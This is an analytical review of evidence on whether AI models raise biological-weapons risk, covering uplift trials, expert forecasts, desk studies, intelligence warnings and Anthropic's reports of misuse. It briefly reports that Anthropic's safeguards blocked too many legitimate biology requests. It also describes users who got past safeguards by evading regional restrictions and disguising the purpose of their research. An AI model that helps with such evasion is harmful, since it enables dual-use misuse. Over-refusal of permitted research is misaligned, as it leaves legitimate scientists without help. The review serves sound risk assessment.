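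If a model tripled the chance of success from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time. Even if the model guaranteed success, the trial would miss the effect about a quarter of the time, because two or more of the five people without the model would also succeed. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect the tripling almost every time.

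A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the central tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Forecasters and subject experts expected 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. Only about 6% of participants completed the tasks, so a few more or fewer completions in either group would have changed the comparison. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

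The non-significant result does not rule out an effect. A standard calculation from the published counts suggests that AI is unlikely to have raised the completion rate by more than about 7 percentage points, while the forecasters had expected a rise of 15. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large increase in the share of novices who can do this work with mid-2025 models. But a rise of 7 points from 6.6% would still roughly double the rate, which would matter to someone worried that a few attackers will succeed out of many who try.

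Vaccaro and colleagues argue that trials of dangerous abilities should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. How large an increase should worry a government is not a question that statistical methods can settle. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 80 people per group to have that chance of detecting a rise to 25%, which is about the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take roughly 720 per group.

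Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, which is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. They propose treating an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In small trials, this warning could be false. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, a comparison group of ten people will contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group with AI would then make the ratio infinite.

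### Why the results arrive late

Participants in the Active Site trial finished on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Most of the delay came before the participants finished. The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people who could spare eight weeks. Afterwards, an advisory board considered whether publication could help anyone do harm.

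Four leading models came out while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to the new releases from the three companies, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The results are therefore mostly about models that were already being replaced by the end of the trial. The other trials have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also published in February 2026 on models from the first half of 2025, and the Los Alamos paper on o1 is dated December 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

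Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for a trial like this. The METR post proposes running one roughly every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are reliable. The author accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A bad result would come too late for a model that anyone can download and keep.

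Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula based on earlier trials. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. But there are few trials to base the formula on. Their paper lists nine published experiments on harmful tasks, eight of them about biological or similar weapons. The number of participants is missing for four of those eight, and data are available for only one, OpenAI's from 2024.

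Rodriguez and colleagues took a more modest approach, comparing the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models. The 2026 models were more accurate, and one recommended the right DNA pieces and assembly method where an older model had got both wrong. This evidence is useful because the questions came from real novices, but good advice does not guarantee success. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did worse than the models they were using.

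### The limits of proxy tasks

Every trial in the table used a proxy task or stopped at a written plan. In some ways, participants in the Active Site trial had an easier time than an attacker would. They worked in a well-stocked laboratory and did not have to buy anything, set anything up or hide what they were doing. The researchers simplified the DNA-assembly task and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. Completing all three central tasks therefore did not show that a participant could build a laboratory or make a virus from start to finish.

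In other ways, the participants were worse off than an attacker might be. They had eight weeks of half-days and were not allowed to study at home or ask another person for help. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and an attacker might be more strongly motivated. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, though a determined person would probably have tried this. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

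Some of these differences would make a real attacker less likely to succeed than the trial's participants, and others would make success more likely. Nobody knows which have the larger effect, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out. An attacker who could not get the materials would never reach the stage that the trial tested, while one with a laboratory job and a year to spare might do much better than the undergraduates in Cambridge.

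Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and the equipment required, then using the similarity between a proxy task and the dangerous task it stands in for to judge how far to trust the proxy. In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, a harmless protein task has a similarity of 0.78 to the planning of a dangerous acquisition, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. To replace these with real numbers, researchers would also have to measure uplift on the target tasks, which they are not allowed to do for the most dangerous ones. They could test the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but would then have to assume that it also holds for weapons.

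A good proxy also can't be too easy or too hard, because either makes uplift difficult to see. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, since most people could complete it without AI, although hints from staff probably helped. In the Active Site trial, the central tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished them. The first researchers to try a task have to guess how hard it will be, and pilot tests misled Hong and colleagues about this.

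Both laboratory trials tested people with little experience. According to the METR post, trials of experts working on new kinds of weapon would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Governments also worry about skilled groups, but the evidence on those groups consists of written plans and small exercises.

Models may also come to need less human help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to carry out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Someone who could leave the bench work to automated equipment would not need manual skill, so a trial of novices using pipettes would be weak evidence of what that person could do.

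### The critique by Peppin and colleagues, two years on

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early research in late 2024 and concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. In the earliest exercise they examined, from 2023, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan the release of a pandemic pathogen. The organisers concluded that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI made that check and found no significant benefit from using chatbots.

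Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step towards an attack. They knew of no experiment that linked better information from a chatbot to success at the later steps, and they recommended that researchers study all the steps instead of concentrating on the information models can provide.

The part of this argument about information is now out of date. Trials by Anthropic, AISI, and Zhang and colleagues all found that people with newer models did significantly better than people with only the internet. The argument was also weak from the start because it rested on treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there was no meaningful difference. RAND's trial had only four to six teams in each condition, so it could have detected only a very large effect. In 2025, RAND itself argued that newer models raise the risk.

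The argument about laboratory work has held up better. The Active Site trial, which is close to what Peppin and colleagues had asked for, found that AI models did not enable many more novices to complete the work, even though the models outscored virologists on written tests.

The case that this part is also out of date depends on two claims from people at SecureBio. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled the participants. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience protects the public less than many officials assume. Well over half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected, which fits this view. The very low completion rate for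 the three central tasks together fits it less well, unless an attacker could avoid the hardest of them.

Both sides have some interest in the outcome. Peppin worked at Cohere and one of his co-authors at Mistral AI, both of which develop models, and SecureBio makes tests of biological risk. Repeating the Active Site trial with models from 2026 would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument, but nobody has published a repeat. According to the METR post, a second trial would at least be easier to interpret than the first, because researchers have now measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

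## Expert panels, workshops, forecasts and desk studies

Experiments with volunteers take months and stop well short of a weapon, so governments also ask experts for their judgment. That judgment becomes official evidence in several ways. A government can commission a panel, as the US Defense Department did with the National Academies. Officials can attend a workshop and take what they hear back to their offices. An assessment can also cite a survey or a desk study, which is research done from documents instead of experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did this when it stated that 61.5% of the most worrying biological tools were fully open source, a figure based on a judgment about eight pieces of software.

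### The National Academies committee

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before the report came out. The National Academies asked the committee to consider how AI-enabled design tools, and the biological data used to train them, could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, especially from transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The report's limited coverage of chatbots therefore isn't evidence that the committee thought them harmless.

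Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, co-chaired the committee, according to the National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The National Academies' biographies show that some members had ties to industry, including Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company Ginkgo. These members know what the tools can do in practice, but their companies may have a stake in how governments regulate those tools.

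The Academies publish the members' biographies and the agendas of public meetings. They also send drafts to outside reviewers. They name these reviewers but keep their comments confidential, and they do not ask them to endorse the conclusions. A reader can see who took part and which papers the members relied on, but not what the members argued about before they agreed on a text.

The committee examined three harmful uses and found that existing tools could design molecules such as toxins, gave limited help with making an existing pathogen more virulent, and could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary training data did not exist. Someone would still have to make and test whatever a tool designed. A committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

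Part of the committee's finding on new viruses soon needed qualifying. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 seminar, describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. These viruses are much simpler than the ones that cause pandemics, and they do not infect people. The experiment doesn't show that an AI tool could design a virus that infects people, but officials can no longer cite the committee for the broader claim that AI cannot design a virus at all.

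The committee expected its findings to become outdated. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the committee recommended an "if-then" approach instead of blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. For instance, if researchers collect a certain kind of data, the government should watch for the abilities that a tool trained on it might have. This may be the most useful part of the committee's work, because testing today's tools can show that they fail but not what they would need to succeed.

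### What a workshop record leaves out

On 12 June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, held a roundtable with more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. Congressional staff and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, attended. The Federation published *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) seven months later. Its main finding is that the testing of AI models is not keeping up with the models.

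The Federation does not list the participants and almost never indicates how many held a view. "Several" thought that chatbots could lower barriers to biological knowledge, while "others" cautioned that tacit knowledge, unpredictable experiments and poor data still hold people back. Readers can't tell how many "others" there were or whether they had relevant expertise. One paragraph in the conclusion begins "Despite this disagreement", but the previous paragraph describes only uncertainty, so it isn't clear who disagreed or about what.

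The selection of participants is also hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, co-organised the event and paid for both the event and the report. A member of its staff wrote one of the three background papers that participants received in advance. The organisers may have invited people with a wide range of views, but readers cannot check this without the guest list.

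The background papers summarised much of the published evidence, including the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, Anthropic's decision to add safeguards, and the Virology Capabilities Test. When participants then said that models were advancing quickly and that the evidence was out of date, they may partly have been repeating what they had just read. The report also cites published work, including RAND's trial, in footnotes to some of its accounts of what participants said. These footnotes were probably added afterwards, so it is hard to tell which points came from the discussion and which came from the literature.

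The policy proposals reflect the participants' views even less directly, because the Federation based them on the discussion "and subsequent analysis". It warns that including a proposal does not imply that any participant endorsed it, so the report does not show that 50 experts want stricter screening of DNA orders.

The roundtable was more informative on matters that no model test covers but that people who work in government are well placed to know about. Participants described how responsibility for AI and biology is split between agencies, and one pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

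Organisers can record opinions more carefully, for example by collecting them before participants hear from one another. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes questionnaires that participants filled in before a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts in Paris.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives numerical forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute found the experts through leading biology laboratories, a professional consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who go to such workshops may worry about AI-enabled biological risk more than other biologists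 do.

The institute asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how this probability would change in various scenarios, including 13 about what AI could do.

It ran a second survey connected to the Active Site laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This time the question also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" outbreaks included laboratory accidents, so the answers are not estimates of the risk of an attack alone.

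| Survey | What respondents assumed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | Nothing further | 0.3% |
| First, experts only | AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| First, experts only | AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First, experts only | The same, but with protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |
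| Second, all respondents | Nothing further | 0.3% |
| Second, 65 who answered again | Nothing further, but they now knew the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Second, all respondents | A repeat of the trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Two of the experts' answers in the first survey are hard to reconcile. They put the risk at 1.5% if a model did very well on a written test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, which would be a much bigger change. The difference may be noise, but even equal figures would be strange. The experts probably meant "a lot more than now" in both cases, and the decimal places make their answers look more exact than they are.

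Most participants in the first survey expected models to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The second survey took place after o3's result, and its median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline and below the 1.5% its participants had forecast if models reached that level. The two groups of respondents were different, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that high scores alarm people less once they have seen them than when they imagine them in advance. Officials who quote the fivefold increase should also mention the later figure.

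Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Events will not soon show which estimates are right. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it were 1.5%.

The trial let the institute check forecasts against actual results. The virologists did worst. Their median forecasts were that 30% of novices would complete the three central tasks with the internet alone and 40% with AI. The superforecasters' figures were 8% and 16%, and the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. Because there were only 17 virologists, Parry and colleagues are cautious about concluding that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the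 subject.

Three months later, the institute showed respondents the results and one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The trial was probably one reason the median fell, but seeing other people's answers may also have contributed. The respondents expected newer models to make only a modest difference. They predicted that 7% of novices using AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

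### How the Global Risk Index scored biological tools

The Global Risk Index, by Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, is a desk study of specialised tools. Bengio and colleagues took the figures of 23% and 61.5% from it. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had also used a chart from the index, showing the growing number of biological tools.

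Zakaria, of RAND Europe, explains the method in the seminar slides. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a literature search and the rest through expert suggestions and a targeted search. They narrowed these to 367 that might be at the leading edge, and then to 57. They rated each of the 57 on how far its abilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the two ratings into one score.

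RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 tools (23%) were rated "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber". Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were open-source. If the researchers had rated one of those eight Amber instead, the open-source share would have fallen to 58%.

The researchers also chose the 57 tools to cover a variety of tasks, designs and "misuse-relevant capabilities", rather than at random, so the 23% cannot be applied to the other 1,074 tools. A different, equally reasonable selection could have produced a noticeably different percentage.

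The 61.5% figure for open-source tools is partly a result of the scoring method. Availability is part of the score, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable one that its makers keep private. Finding out whether dangerous abilities are unusually common in open tools would require comparing tools on ability alone.

Outsiders cannot redo the scoring because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research event, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution against misuse. They had to use a different database to study how governments regulate such tools. Withholding the names is defensible, since a list of the most dangerous free software would help people who want to cause harm.

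The index is better suited to its original purpose of choosing which tools to examine more closely. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority tools, so a Red rating is a reason to test a tool rather than a test result. RAND is now building a continuously updated successor, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences", so officials will be able to see more of the reasoning behind a rating than readers of their reports can.

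### The claim that models already help

The most alarming desk study is *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), released in June 2025. RAND published a revised version that December. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because the assessments wrongly assume that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, and because benchmarks overlook how much models can help both novices and skilled people.

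Part of Brent and McKelvey's evidence is historical. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training, and past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. They use these cases to derive "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a person has to get right, and argue that a language model can describe them in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. In the final version of their paper, they conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

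The conversations are reasonable evidence that the models could state the material correctly, but they don't show that the models could guide a user, because nobody followed the instructions and there was no comparison with a search engine. The user's expertise also matters, and Brent and McKelvey knew enough to recognise a good answer, unlike many of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The main result of the Active Site trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, though they could reply that the trial's participants were not the motivated users they have in mind.

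Other RAND researchers, including those who ran its 2024 trial, have been less alarmed. In August 2026, the lead author on a new RAND report about safeguards said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). An official who writes that "RAND found" something about AI and bioweapons should name the study.

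### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey's argument conflicts with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the 2014 book that Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that weapons work is difficult. She studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes, among others, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s. In her account, a second laboratory often couldn't reproduce a process from written instructions without the people who had developed it. Secrecy and bad management also kept skilled people from learning from one another.

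The two sides rely on different kinds of case. The state programmes aimed to produce reliable weapons in quantity, which gave them many opportunities to fail. The Norwegian needed to succeed only once, and he worked with chemicals, which are usually more predictable than living things. His case is also known because he succeeded, whereas people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record. It therefore shows that an untrained person can do such work, but not how often one would succeed.

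Brent and McKelvey also differ slightly from Ouagrham-Gormley in what they mean when they ask whether knowledge can be written down. Brent and McKelvey show that people can describe the steps in words, while Ouagrham-Gormley shows that people who had such descriptions still struggled. Both can be true, just as a manual can describe every step of parking a car and learners will still hit the kerb. Neither side's historical cases involved a chatbot that could correct a learner's mistakes.

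The organisational part of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument could support either side. A chatbot cannot make members of a secretive group trust one another. But if much of the difficulty came from getting many specialists to work together, a model that could replace several of them might let a smaller group avoid the problem. This possibility is more relevant to fears about skilled groups than about novices.

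### When experts add to the published tests

In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that chatbots "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing new beyond the internet. Peppin and colleagues quote this to support their own conclusion from the published trials. The commission limited its statement to "at this time", so it covers only the models available then. Repeating it in a later assessment would lend that assessment the commission's authority without adding evidence about current models.

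Experts add most on questions that tests cannot answer, such as which data a future tool would need or where agencies fail to cooperate. They also help when they commit to a prediction before a result is known, because others can then check their judgment. Risk models provide only some new information. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability test results into estimates of annual deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers, and compares the author's estimates with those of six experts and five superforecasters. The test results were already known, but the assumptions that connect them to deaths are new, and the author says these need better evidence.

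## Classified intelligence and company reports of misuse

Evidence on whether anyone is trying to make a biological weapon with AI comes mostly from intelligence agencies, which watch suspects, and from developers, which can read what people ask their models. Both publish only a small part of what they know. In October 2026, the head of MI5 said the misuse he feared most had not happened. A month earlier, Anthropic had described five cases in which it banned accounts over concerns about biological research.

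### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum's most definite claim about AI and terrorism in his speech on 13 October was that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). The claim did not mention biology. McCallum was describing real cases, but "seeking to" leaves open whether AI helped the terrorists.

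His claim about biological weapons was weaker. He worried most that AI could change the threat from existing or even new bioweapons, but this had not happened yet. His concern about unsophisticated attackers was also a forecast. According to the CNN story in Egypt Independent, they might become more capable if governments failed to put effective "guardrails" around the technology.

Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states, but McCallum, the MI5 chief, gave much more evidence about the states. He said police had arrested more than 50 people over Iran-linked plots, and that a man had been charged the previous month with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. Anyone can follow a prosecution like that through the courts. The press accounts of his speech include no comparable evidence on biology.

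"Not yet" could also mean that MI5 knew of no attack, of no finished weapon, or of no serious attempt. If a group had spent a month asking a chatbot about pathogens and then given up, McCallum could still have truthfully said that the outcome he feared had not happened.

Even so, his admission probably deserves more weight than his warning. He was announcing a new centre to deal with threats from AI, so a real biological case would have helped him explain why Britain needed it. He might have had to keep quiet about a case still under investigation, but he had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

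Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Constantin from a Guardian article, was more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups than about amateurs. She said that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained big barriers. McCallum was worried about a different group, and MI5 has published nothing that would help a reader decide which is more dangerous.

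Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, has since given a similar warning. She told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Her "may" is no stronger than McCallum's "potential". She could have had new intelligence or been repeating a view that the British agencies already shared.

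### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

The centre McCallum announced is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. He said its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how it would work, he said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico Europe report that Constantin cites. Without it, departments might offer competing views.

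The mix of staff could be useful because AISI's scientists know what models can do, while the police and MI5 know more about who is trying to cause harm. A model that can explain how to grow a virus is more worrying if MI5 is watching someone who wants to grow one. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the new centre made sense as a response to a fast-changing threat, although her examples were about propaganda, not biology.

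A single version of the truth can also hide useful disagreement. If AISI's scientists thought a risk was high and the police thought it was low, a minister might learn more from knowing that than from an agreed "medium".

The AI centre is MI5's third of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre sets the national threat level, which is public, but does not publish the intelligence behind each decision. If the AI centre does the same, the public will get a clearer official judgment but no more evidence.

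### The wording of the American assessment

The latest *Annual Threat Assessment* gives no view on AI-enabled bioweapons, and its pages on terrorism mention neither AI nor biological weapons. In those pages, the U.S. Intelligence Community writes that the most likely attack inside the United States would come from a lone offender, and its examples include a vehicle attack and an attempted stabbing.

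Defense One (2026) reports that the new edition gives AI far more prominence than the previous two, but that the 2024 edition mentioned the hypothetical development of new chemical weapons. The agencies might have lost interest in the idea, found nothing to support it, or decided to discuss it only in private. The assessment also focuses on the coming year, so it might omit a danger that the agencies expect in 2030. The omission is therefore not a finding that the risk is low.

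It covers state weapons programmes in much more detail. According to the agencies, before the war that began in February 2026, Iran still intended to research biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes. North Korea was still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. Adversary states "probably" keep their chemical and biological programmes partly because they believe the United States and its allies have such weapons too. Tests of AI models could not have produced these judgments, which concern what governments want and believe.

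Under analytic standards that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, "probably" means a likelihood of 55% to 80%. The agencies also write that advances in biotechnology "could" lead to novel biological threats. The standards give no range for "could", so it might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

The standards also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might think something is 70% likely because a single informant said so, or because ten independent sources point that way, and should be much more confident in the second case. The pages on AI and on weapons of mass destruction do not give a confidence level for any judgment or describe the sources.

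The agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, make it harder for them to detect new weapons work or follow its progress. Biotechnology is one example, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may buy much of the same equipment. Because such work is harder to detect, an agency's report that it found none is weak evidence that none exists.

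British intelligence agencies had contributed to a public assessment of AI before McCallum's speech. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the government released a paper on the safety and security risks of generative AI up to 2025. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the analysis published that day included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. His description doesn't show whether a particular judgment came from an informant, an intercepted message or a scientific paper.

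### What secret evidence can add

Intelligence is most valuable on questions that public research can hardly answer. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet scientists would not have published what he knew, and no experiment in a Western laboratory could have revealed it.

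Agencies and police can also learn about attempts that fail. In 1993, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill. The authorities found out what the cult had done only after its nerve gas attack on the city's subway two years later. Failures like this can show where would-be attackers get stuck and whether better advice would have helped them. Today, the evidence might include a seized laptop with a year of chatbot conversations on it, along with a record of which experiments had worked.

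Nothing of that kind is public. Agencies have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing how they learned of a plot could expose an informant or teach the next group what to avoid. But a reader of a one-sentence warning has almost nothing to assess. An agency might warn about AI and bioweapons because it had watched a group use a chatbot to plan an attack, because its staff had attended a briefing on AISI's test results, or because they had read the developers' system cards. The warning could be identical in each case, although only the group's plan would be new evidence.

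Such a warning should change a reader's mind very little. Suppose an agency would issue it 95% of the time if it had strong secret evidence, and 80% of the time if it had only read the published research. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance of strong secret evidence at about 54%, a rise of only four points, because the agency would be nearly as likely to issue the warning either way. A statement that police had found a laboratory and a chatbot's instructions in the same house should change the estimate much more, because an agency could hardly make that statement without the evidence.

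Even a completely honest official can rely on a poor source, as American and British officials did over Iraq. A listener who trusts the agency but can't see the source can't tell when this has happened.

### Anthropic's five cases

Developers have a different view of the people who might misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology.

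All five biology cases in the 154-page report concern dual-use research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, adds that the examples include possible gain-of-function research, experiments that give a germ new or stronger abilities. Users had bypassed Claude's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work.

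Anthropic's safety measures brought the cases to its attention, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company's account of its conventional-weapons cases shows in more detail how such detection can work. In one case, a user in China was building software to help suppress air defences, and both account information and content flagged by the safeguards pointed to links with Chinese military research institutions.

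AI developers' records can sometimes reveal weapons work, including failures, almost as it happens. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group's members returned to ask Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic writes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover this kind of work by piecing it together from recovered hardware and public sources.

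A developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its model. Anthropic describes its visibility into the Yemeni programme as limited, and says it has no evidence that the group fielded a working device. In a biological project, the developer would usually not see the laboratory work. It might learn from a conversation that someone asked how to change a virus, but not whether they had the virus, a freezer to store it in or any intention of doing the experiment.

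Anthropic withheld many details. In the parts on hacking and conventional weapons, it identifies most of the groups by code number and most of their victims only by type, such as "an airline". The Associated Press story carried by the American radio station WDBO mentions snippets of malicious code and prompts. Readers can see the extracts the company chose, but not the conversations around them. This matters particularly in biology, where a question about making a virus spread more easily could sound sinister by itself but routine after twenty questions about a vaccine.

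### What Anthropic did not claim

Anthropic writes that the five cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Because they aren't a representative sample, nobody can use them to calculate how often people try to misuse Claude for biology or to conclude that the problem is growing.

Anthropic claims only that the research could have helped someone make a weapon. Showing that the researchers wanted one would take much more evidence. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users do not announce that they want to build a biological weapon and kill everybody. According to Engadget's report on the interview, work on a new vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon, and Anthropic erred on the side of caution because of the possible consequences.

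Some headlines omitted this distinction. Engadget's described Anthropic catching scientists using Claude "to further biological weapon research", which sounds as if their purpose were established. CNN's "possible attempts" is closer to what Klein said. An official who cites the cases from a headline could easily present a precaution as the discovery of weapons research.

The users' evasions suggest misuse, but they may have innocent explanations. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use Claude, so a biologist there with a harmless project would have to get around the regional controls just as a weapons scientist would. Hiding the purpose of the research is more suspicious, but Anthropic has found that its safeguards blocked too many legitimate biology requests, and a frustrated researcher might reword a question to get an answer. These explanations become less likely as the deception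 gets longer and more elaborate, but judging that requires the full conversations.

Case studies like these also cannot measure how much Claude helped. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. But it had no comparison group, and biologists skilled enough to attempt gain-of-function research might have done the same work with a search engine and a few more weeks.

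Anthropic found none of this misuse on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic says its newest models restrict biological research more tightly, which may have deterred people. Those models were also available for only part of the period, and anyone who got past their stronger safeguards might have been better at avoiding detection.

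### How outsiders reacted

The report came out during a week of alarming statements from people who work in AI. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether such warnings were accurate or a way to advertise AI's power before a company went public. She did not know, and thought the truth was probably somewhere in the middle. She was asking about the warnings in general, but her question also applies to Anthropic's cases. They suggest that Claude is good enough that serious biologists break the rules to use it, and that Anthropic is alert enough to catch them. Both claims benefit the company, but they could still be true.

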